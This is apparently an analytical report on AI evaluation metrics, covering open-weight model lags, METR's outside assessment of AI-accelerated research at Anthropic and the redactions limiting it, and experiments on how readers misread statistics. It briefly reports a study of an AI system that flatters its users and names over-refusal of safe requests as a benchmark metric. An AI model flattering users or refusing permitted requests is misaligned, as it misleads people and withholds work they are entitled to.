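A model usually does better when it can spend more on a task, by reasoning for longer or trying again. A single score therefore comes from one point on a curve. In a July 2026 review of capability metrics, METR distinguishes several ways to summarise the curve, including these three:

- **Score at fixed spending** gives every model the same budget. It works well if scores stop rising at a modest budget, and poorly if they keep rising.
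- **Score at a plateau** is the score at which further spending adds little. Some models may never reach one.
- **Cost of reaching a fixed score** is the least a user must spend to get a given level of performance. It has no finite value for a model that can't get there.

Suppose two invented models have these success rates, and neither improves beyond $1,000 per task.

| Spending per task | Cheaper model | Leading model |
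|---|---|---|
| $1 | 45% | 25% |
| $10 | 60% | 55% |
| $100 | 62% | 75% |
| $1,000 | 62% | 80% |

An evaluator could truthfully rank either model first, depending on the budget or target score used to compare them. The cheaper model scores 5 points higher at $10, but 13 points lower at $100 and 18 points lower at the plateau. It can reach 60% for $10, while the leading model needs about $18 if its score rises evenly with the logarithm of spending. Only the leading model can reach 75%.

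Real curves show a similar pattern. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A test with a small token budget would have shown no gap between the two models.

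On narrower tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. This comparison excludes every task that either model sometimes failed, so it favours the model whose main weakness is stalling on harder work.

The ranking of leading models can also depend on the effort setting. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis at maximum effort but only ties with its rivals at a lower setting.

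METR adds that users may value an improvement from 95% to 100% far more than one from 40% to 45%. To determine which model is better, a buyer who knows the whole curve must therefore still decide what each score is worth and subtract the cost of getting it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Two estimates from late 2026 seem to disagree. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed model. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in cybersecurity is six to seven months.

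Raschka uses an Artificial Analysis index that keeps a common scale over time. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day on which a public closed model matched or exceeded its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's release on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. A report could therefore correctly give the lag as about two months or three, depending on whether it measures to Kimi's release or to 3 December.

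Epoch's estimate is for a different model, GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart report that the model scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Counting back from October, that is a lag of six to seven months, though they caution that some scores come from only a few tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after this estimate, so the two figures don't show that open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general.

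The definition of catching up can affect the measured lag as much as the subject does. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of randomly resampled versions of the data. Requiring the open-weight model to have a higher best estimate would have raised the lag to six months. Under the looser 5% rule, noisier data can make the lag look shorter because it makes it harder to show that the closed model is better.

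Epoch builds its index from bounded scores but puts models on an open-ended scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which models each score as

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With α = 1, the gap in capability between the two models in the opening example would grow from 2.4 to 6.9, while the gap in accuracy fell from 9 points to 0.1. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture all of a model's abilities. Claude models, for instance, did better at coding than their overall capability predicted.

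Other estimates fall in the same range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits METR's time horizons and finds a lag of 4.4 months.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, averaged since January | 4 months, or 6 with the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Up to 7 months |
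| Mozilla, September 2026 | Time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open-weight model | 3 months, or 2 at its release |

The lags reported by AISI, Epoch and Raschka show no consistent trend in the gap. AISI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity narrowed from the six to ten months it had been for most of 2025. Epoch's estimate of the general lag widened slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Raschka's figures for the lag at release rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

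The difference in ability can also grow while the lag shrinks. Suppose the lag falls from seven months to four, while the time leading models' horizons take to double falls from seven months to three. The leader's horizon would then be 2.5 times as long as the cheaper model's, up from twice as long. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, which he thought was fewer months behind than earlier open-weight models, "but the months are denser now".

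### Which estimate a policy reader needs

Officials preparing for cyberattacks need the cybersecurity estimates, especially those based on long simulated attacks, which are closer to what concerns them than narrow tasks are. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no safeguards. But every estimate in the table measures a past lag. GLM-5.3 matched the leading models from the spring, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will match the 171 that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored in October. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April.

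For urgent decisions, knowing whether a model can do a specific task may be more useful than knowing how many months it trails closed models. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Firefox's developers need to ship fixes faster whether closed models could do this one month earlier or seven months earlier.

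A government department choosing a model for office work would learn more from a general index such as Raschka's, together with the cost of reaching the quality it needs. If it must run the model on its own machines, the lag behind the leading models will be longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that Mozilla's figure compares models running on providers' servers. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below.

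Officials who want to know how far China is behind the United States need to compare models by country. The open-weight model that Raschka ranks best is Chinese, and it is about three months behind the leading closed models, which American companies make. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind them, so China is about three months ahead among open-weight models. All these estimates leave out unreleased models, so they may understate how far ahead the leading companies are.

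## AI-accelerated research at Anthropic: a company's report and an outside assessment

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. On 5 November METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Five days later Anthropic amended its S-1 (the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public) to state that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress.

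### The threshold and the four documents

SiliconANGLE quotes the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) By that point, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up.

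| Document | Indicator | Compared with | Result | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Pace of progress, with models up to 15 July | Pace before AI sped up research | Less than 2 times | Less confident than before |
| METR's review of that report, 5 November | One of Anthropic's leading indicators | Earlier pace | 1.97 times | Plausible that the models had crossed the threshold |
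| METR's own assessment, 5 November | Improvement on well-specified tasks, as of October | March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Anthropic's amended S-1, 10 November | Expected future models and overall rate of progress | The policy's threshold | Threshold met | Rests on expectation, not on observation of current models |

### "Less than two" or "roughly two"

Anthropic gave METR both the public version of the August report and a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two.

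METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases accurately describe 1.97. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2 and were equally likely to be too high or too low, there would be about a 44% chance that the true figure exceeds two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not enough to make "not yet" a safe summary.

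In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but objected to the claim about the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The private figures best support this criticism. METR's later estimate for October is weaker support because progress could have sped up after July.

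Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a company analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy. He did not address the criticism of the August report.

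### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided figures on how it trains its models, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

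The 1.9 figure is a ratio of two slopes, so it depends on which models are in the data. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year until October 2025. If the best released model is 13 points higher nine months later, the new pace is about 17 points a year, or 1.7 times the old one. Including an unreleased model that is 19 points higher after twelve months would raise the ratio to 1.9.

Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the rate had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and not otherwise changed, but the internal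 models rule out that reading.

The ratio also depends on the baseline, and METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 20% higher than in the data, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the statistical interval. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team.

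News reports usually shortened the comparison to "a year ago", although METR compared the current pace with an average over 19 months. KSL's summary said Anthropic was "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year", which confuses speed with acceleration. Development can be twice as fast as last year without its pace increasing any faster than it did then.

### Code, staff output and faster research

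Anthropic and its staff have produced several larger numbers, which measure other things.

| Measure | Figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 with 2021–2024 |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times | Working with the best internal model and working without AI |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% | August 2026; below 1% in February |
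| Improvement in models' index scores | 1.9 times | Since October 2025 and before |

**Code.** In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Writing for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated what it would imply about a researcher's total output if each line were as useful as before. One standard economic model treats output as

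code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 50% and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times as much output.

The answer changes if coding and other work can't substitute for each other. A researcher who needs an hour of other work for every hour of coding could at most double their code output, even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise would then mean that most of the extra code was padding or had little value. Kwa presents the assumptions as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

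The twelvefold figure for staff output comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. METR considers it very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier survey. It also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

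Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter interpretation of such claims. Under it, a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

Even if staff really do work 12 times as fast, research might be only about twice as fast. Suppose half of a project's time goes on staff work and half on waiting for experiments to run. If only the staff work speeds up, the project takes 54% of its original time, so research is about 1.8 times as fast.

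Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. The 26% figure measures who does the work, not the speed of research. If that work had once taken 26% of research time and now took none, with everything else unchanged, research would be 1.35 times as fast.

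None of these figures shows that AI caused the models to improve faster, so METR had to rule out other explanations. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone, but it considers this number very uncertain.

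That 80% could also affect whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. Anthropic would be at the threshold if a reader counts the whole speed-up, but below it if the reader counts only AI's contribution.

### A threshold met on expectation

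In the amended S-1, Anthropic based its statement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on its observations of current models. Either condition is enough under the policy, so the company did not have to determine whether current models had already doubled the pace.

An expected trigger makes sense because observation is slow and imprecise. After a full year of scores, METR's interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and a company that waited until the whole interval was above two might start security work long after it needed to. METR's findings also give some support to Anthropic's forecast, since METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that finding because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

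The weakness of an expected trigger is that outsiders can't see most of what the forecast depends on. Anthropic's wording is also ambiguous, since it could mean that current models have not doubled the pace, or only that the company is not relying on them to make its case. Its "overall rate of progress" is partly something the company has observed. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

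An investor might take the statement as good news about future products, or as a warning about the cost of the safeguards that come with the threshold. According to KSL, Anthropic planned to sell shares later that month. It therefore had reason to emphasize evidence of rapid progress, which could attract investors, but also to downplay it, because it could bring demands for tighter control.

A regulator would want to know when the threshold was crossed, and the statement about expectations doesn't give a date. Anthropic acknowledged the crossing in a filing of 10 November, but METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it, almost four months earlier. If safeguards were due as soon as the threshold was crossed, whether they were late could depend on that difference.

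Safety researchers may welcome a company's decision to act on a forecast, but they also need to know how fast progress is now, because that determines how long they have to study one model before it helps build the next. METR's estimate of about two, even with its wide range, is more useful here than a statement that the threshold has been met.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish also called the material commercially sensitive and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

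The safety argument is strongest for details of what is driving the speed-up, which a competitor could copy. It is weaker for summary figures, because a competitor learns very little about how to train a model from the number 1.97. The commercial argument may also be valid, but withholding information for commercial reasons protects Anthropic whether or not publication would make anyone less safe.

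METR negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are. They can still check several things:

- Anyone can test the released models and compare their progress before and after October 2025.
- Readers can see how the estimate changes when METR adds the unreleased models, although the scores for those models come from Anthropic. If the company releases them, outsiders will be able to test those scores.
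- Readers can question the choice of baseline and the use of easily checked tasks without seeing any private data.

Readers can't reconstruct the 80% estimate. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters for a threshold based on expected progress. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Another evaluator with the same access might therefore reach a different conclusion, and readers couldn't tell which was better supported.

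### What OpenAI could have blocked

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced three incompatible time horizons, took place under a confidentiality agreement with different terms. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post before METR published it. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

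METR could publish its main conclusions from its work with Anthropic, but not most of the evidence for them. In its evaluation with OpenAI, it could freely publish only the parts that relied on information that had since become public, so it had no formal right to publish even its conclusions if they depended on private data. Its judgement about automated AI research may have been restricted for this reason, because it relied partly on scores from OpenAI.

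The absence of conspicuous redactions in the Sol evaluation is not a reason to trust it more than a report with visible redactions, because a company with the power to block a conclusion can do so without leaving a visible gap. METR warns against treating the Sol evaluation as formal oversight. Its disclosure of OpenAI's rights gives readers a reason for caution that they could not have found in the results.

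Giving developers the right to review a report does not necessarily remove important evidence from it. METR states that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, omits no redacted information that was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to KSL, but it depends on them for free access to their models. A developer unhappy with one assessment could therefore decline to take part in the next.

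## What experiments show about how readers interpret statistics

Experiments can test whether the choice of number changes readers' conclusions, because researchers randomly give readers different versions of the same result and compare their responses. A case study can show that readers reached different conclusions, but not that the choice of number was the reason. Most of the experiments come from medicine and climate science, and few concern AI evaluations.

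### A halved risk, or one person in 100

A drug that lowers the chance of death from 2% to 1% halves the risk. It also lowers the risk by one percentage point, so doctors would have to treat 100 people to prevent one death. A reader told only that the drug halves the risk can't work out the other two figures, because a fall from 40% to 20% is also a halving.

*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* asked family doctors whether they would take medication to cut their risk of cardiovascular death by 50% over ten years, and 68% said yes. Only 18% would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. The second question replaced a relative reduction with absolute percentages, but it also replaced the risk of dying with the chance of avoiding death, which could have affected the answers.

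*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites two older studies that compared relative and absolute reductions more directly.

| Question | Agreed, relative figure | Agreed, absolute figure |
|---|---|---|
| Patients: would you choose this medicine? | 57% | 15% |
| Doctors: is this drug effective? | 94% | 68% |
| Patients: is this drug effective? | 90% | 67% |

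When the doctors' version described the same two-point change as an increase in survival instead of a reduction in deaths, agreement fell further, to 52%.

The most careful summary of the older research is Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review of 35 studies. It reports differences between formats in standard deviations, which measure how much individual answers vary. A positive number means the first format scored higher.

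| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction and absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction and number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction and number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 means that a random reader of the relative figure would be more persuaded than a random reader of the absolute figure about 68% of the time. The two groups understood their figures about equally well, although the interval for that comparison is wide (−0.39 to 0.43). "One in 100" was the hardest version to understand, so replacing a percentage with a count of people doesn't always help. For diagnostic and screening tests, however, readers understood natural frequencies, such as 100 of 1,000 people, better than percentages.

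Health professionals and the public responded similarly. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 studies in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* and again found that relative differences influenced people more. However, none of the comparisons in the Cochrane review measured behaviour, and Ancker, Benda and colleagues, in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found far stronger evidence about perceptions than about behaviour or intentions.

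Most of these studies used hypothetical choices, but Farmer and colleagues worked with the BBC on a real news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version reported that eating mushrooms lowered the chance of impairment by 50%, and the other that it lowered the chance from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. The analysis covered 1,093 readers who followed a link to a survey.

Readers of the 50% version had to guess the two underlying risks. Their median guesses of 17 and 9 in 100 were very close to the actual risks, but 97% of these readers got the figures wrong. For the higher risk, their median error was 11 percentage points, compared with zero for readers of the absolute version. That difference is unsurprising, since readers of the absolute version only had to remember the figures. The more useful result is that readers found the absolute version just as interesting and as easy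 to understand, so the BBC would lose nothing by using it.

Readers of the 50% version also rated the story harder to understand if the survey first asked them for the underlying risks. They seem not to have noticed that the risks were missing until they were asked for them. A reader who learns only that a new model "halves successful attacks" could just as easily overlook the missing attack success rates.

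Relative figures are still useful. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* notes that relative effects are on average more consistent than absolute ones. If a safeguard halves the rate of successful attacks wherever companies install it, a company can apply that figure to its own attack rate, whereas a one-point reduction measured elsewhere is of little use to it. The Cochrane review objects only to reporting relative figures without absolute ones.

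### Favourable wording in abstracts and news stories

Researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look better than the results justify, for example by leaving out the primary outcome or emphasising a favourable subgroup. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes a 2014 experiment by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues with 300 clinicians, including trial investigators and people who had published trials. Each clinician read an abstract, with or without spin, of a cancer trial whose primary outcome was not statistically significant.

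Readers rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, a difference of 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). This is a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Readers of the abstracts with spin also rated the trials as less rigorous, so some may have noticed a problem and still rated the treatment as more likely to help.

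*‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* found that only 2 of 35 reports on spin examined its effect on readers. Later experiments tested this effect on other groups of readers. Shinohara (2017) tested family doctors in Japan, *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* (2026) tested clinicians and researchers on trials of depression treatments, and Boutron (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, tested patients and carers.

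| Readers | Material | Points added by spin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clinicians (2014) | Cancer abstracts | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.35 |
| 622 family doctors (2017) | Psychiatry abstracts, only the conclusion changed | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.42 |
| 190 clinicians and researchers (2026) | Depression abstracts | 0.53 | −0.01 to 1.07 |
| 300 patients and carers (2019) | News of laboratory or animal studies | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
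| 300 patients and carers (2019) | News of early trials | 1.8 | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| 300 patients and carers (2019) | News of later randomised trials | 2.3 | 1.4 to 3.2 |

Shinohara's result is the most useful for report writers. Both groups of doctors saw the primary outcome clearly stated in the results, and only the conclusion differed. Doctors who read the overstated conclusion rated the treatment almost the same as those who read the accurate one, and they considered their conclusion less valid. This suggests that stating the main result clearly can protect readers from a slanted summary, but the 2014 and 2017 experiments also used different readers and different trials, and the difference between 0.71 and 0.07 is not itself statistically significant.

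The 2026 experiment is inconclusive about whether spin affects readers, so it would be wrong to count it as evidence that spin is harmless. Its interval includes both zero and 0.71, and its Bayes factor of 1.8 means that the data were less than twice as likely under one hypothesis (an effect or no effect) as under the other.

The effects on patients and carers were much larger, roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. This may be partly because they lack expertise, but spin in news stories can also be more extreme than spin in abstracts, for instance when a story applies a result in animals to people.

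Statistical significance can change how people read a result. Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, invented a trial in which a drug called Naranex beat another called Bulofil by 1.31 points on a disability scale. They varied whether the abstract had spin and whether the p-value was 0.04 or 0.06, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. The 297 readers, mostly students, then rated their agreement that "Naranex is better than Bulofil" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

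| | Median agreement without spin | Median agreement with spin |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.04 | 7 | 7 |
| p = 0.06 | 1 | 6 |

The estimated benefit was 1.31 points in all four versions, and the confidence intervals were nearly the same. Someone who saw p = 0.06 had good reason to be unsure but little reason to reject the statement outright. But part of the contrast comes from the wording. In the versions without spin, the abstract with p = 0.04 concluded that Naranex was "significantly better", while the one with p = 0.06 reported no statistically significant difference. Many readers may have repeated the abstract's conclusion. Readers could misread the biology trial's result for growing cells (p = 0.059) in the same way.

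### Probability words and the numbers beside them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, assigns fixed probability ranges to certain words. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, "likely" means more than 66%, "very likely" more than 90% and "unlikely" less than 33%. These definitions typically appear in a separate appendix.

Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how the public in 24 countries and 17 languages understands the IPCC's probability terms. One sentence said that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. According to Fordham University, only a small minority of readers took this to mean a probability above 90%, and the vast majority put it at around 70%. Those who chose 70% would think the prediction had about a 30% chance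 of being wrong, when the IPCC means less than 10%.

Printing the numbers beside the words helped considerably, doubling the share of readers whose interpretation of the most extreme terms matched the IPCC's. But most readers could still be wrong. If one in five had understood a term correctly before, for example, two in five would do so afterwards. A separate list of definitions helps less, since readers in an earlier experiment departed from the IPCC's meanings even when they had the list.

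The figures also don't show how closely readers agreed with each other. Readers can disagree widely about what a probability word means when it appears without numbers. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others 50%. Budescu (2016) proposed letting IPCC authors print a narrower range than a word's default when the data allow it, such as "Likely (65%–75%)".

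Word choice can also affect how strong the evidence seems. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues) reports, from eight experiments with 4,150 people, that readers inferred less scientific agreement when an outcome was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". A number printed beside "unlikely" would correct a wrong guess about the probability, but it might not remove the impression that scientists disagree.

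### Readers of AI evaluations

The closest experiment on AI, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), tested what people think of a model after seeing its scores. Each of the 162 participants used one of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Beforehand, they saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity. The reasoning and creativity scores came from a public leaderboard. A third of participants saw a page describing the model they would use, a third saw one describing a stronger model, and a third saw one describing a weaker model.

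Before using the model, people who had seen the stronger description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen the weaker one. After three tasks, the difference was smaller but still present. The quality of the work people produced depended on the actual model, and the description had no significant effect on it.

Unlike the medical experiments, this one gave some readers false information, so it shows that descriptions influence opinions but doesn't show that two accurate presentations of the same score would. The page also combined scores with model names, so the scores alone may not have caused the effect. Morabito and colleagues go further and argue that users' ratings measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model, because the quality of people's work did not predict how their opinions changed. But an AI judge graded that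 work, and its scores correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.30), which would make any real connection harder to detect.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Labels that disclosed the flattery or its effects slightly reduced trust, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Some of these reductions were below 0.15, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. The labels had limited effect on whether people followed the system's advice. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels meant to increase trust did so and another that found no evidence that they did.

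These experiments don't show what a buyer understands by a pass@1 of 65%, or whether an official who sees an 11-hour time horizon thinks that the model works alone for 11 hours. According to *The Trust Paradox* (2026), evidence is limited even on how computer scientists interpret and use leaderboards. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) cites warnings that benchmark scores can be used to support broader claims than the benchmark tasks justify, but these warnings don't measure how often readers draw such conclusions.

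### What carries over from medicine and climate

The findings on relative risk probably carry over best, because the same information, the baseline rate, is missing. A reader told only that an attack success rate "halved" can't work out the rate, just as a patient told only that a risk of death halved can't work out the risk. The size of the effect may differ, because few people have any idea how often attacks on AI agents succeed. Many patients have some idea of how common a disease is, which helped the BBC's readers guess well on average.

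The work on probability words applies to AI risk reports, but a reader's interpretation can be right or wrong only if the report defines its terms, as the IPCC does. When METR judged it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed a safety threshold, one reader could have taken that to mean 20% and another 60%. Both could claim to have understood it, unless METR had defined the word.

The findings on spin are harder to apply to AI evaluations. The doctors in Shinohara's study could compare a slanted conclusion with a primary outcome, but an evaluator who hasn't named a main result in advance has no equivalent to print beside a favourable headline. The medical experiments also don't show which of several accurate headlines works best, which was the choice METR faced over its chart title. The Cochrane review found no studies of policymakers, so predictions about how regulators will read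 a safety score rely on evidence from other groups.

### Misunderstanding a number and weighing it differently

Suppose three companies each face 1,000 attacks a year, and a safeguard costing $20,000 a year lowers the success rate of those attacks from 2% to 1%. It would prevent ten breaches a year at each company.

| | What the manager knows | Cost of a breach | Savings the manager expects | Decision |
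|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2% to 1% | $500 | $5,000 | Decline |
| Company B | 2% to 1% | $50,000 | $500,000 | Buy |
| Company C | "Halves successful attacks", assumed to mean 40% to 20% | $500 | $100,000 | Buy |

The managers of A and B disagree because a breach costs them different amounts, and no change in presentation should alter either decision. The manager of C has made a mistake that seeing the two percentages would correct.

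Randomised experiments help to separate differences in values from differences in interpretation. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in how much they value a benefit or fear a side effect, so different values can't readily explain why 94% of doctors approved of a drug in one format and 68% in the other. The format must have changed what they took from the text. Farmer and colleagues note that readers may treat the choice of format as a hint about what the writer recommends, so the change need not reflect an arithmetic error. Disagreement within a group is harder to interpret. The 32% of doctors who did not call the drug effective after reading the absolute figure may have understood it and thought that a benefit of two percentage points did not justify the extra side effects.

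Researchers running an experiment on AI reports would therefore need to ask readers both what a number means and what they would do about it. If they tested only comprehension, they could miss an effect like the one in the Cochrane review, where relative figures persuaded people more without any clear difference in understanding. They also could not distinguish Company B from Company C by asking only about decisions.

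## What evaluators are asked or required to disclose

Researchers and standards bodies have listed what an evaluation report should contain. An EU code of practice and laws in three US states require some developers to report on safety, but none of them specifies which metric to lead with.

### The same name for different calculations

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018 and records how they calculate their metrics. Benchmarks often use the same familiar metric name for different calculations.

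| Metric | What different benchmarks count |
|---|---|
| Safety score | Keeping forbidden information secret; an equally weighted score for personalised safety; a weighted score for medical safety |
| Refusal rate | Refusing harmful requests; refusing safe requests (usually called over-refusal) |
| Attack success rate | Every successful attack; each successful strategy once; successes graded by severity |

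A 90% refusal rate is good if the requests were harmful and bad if they were safe. Two safety scores may also measure different things, such as secrecy in one test and medical ethics in the other.

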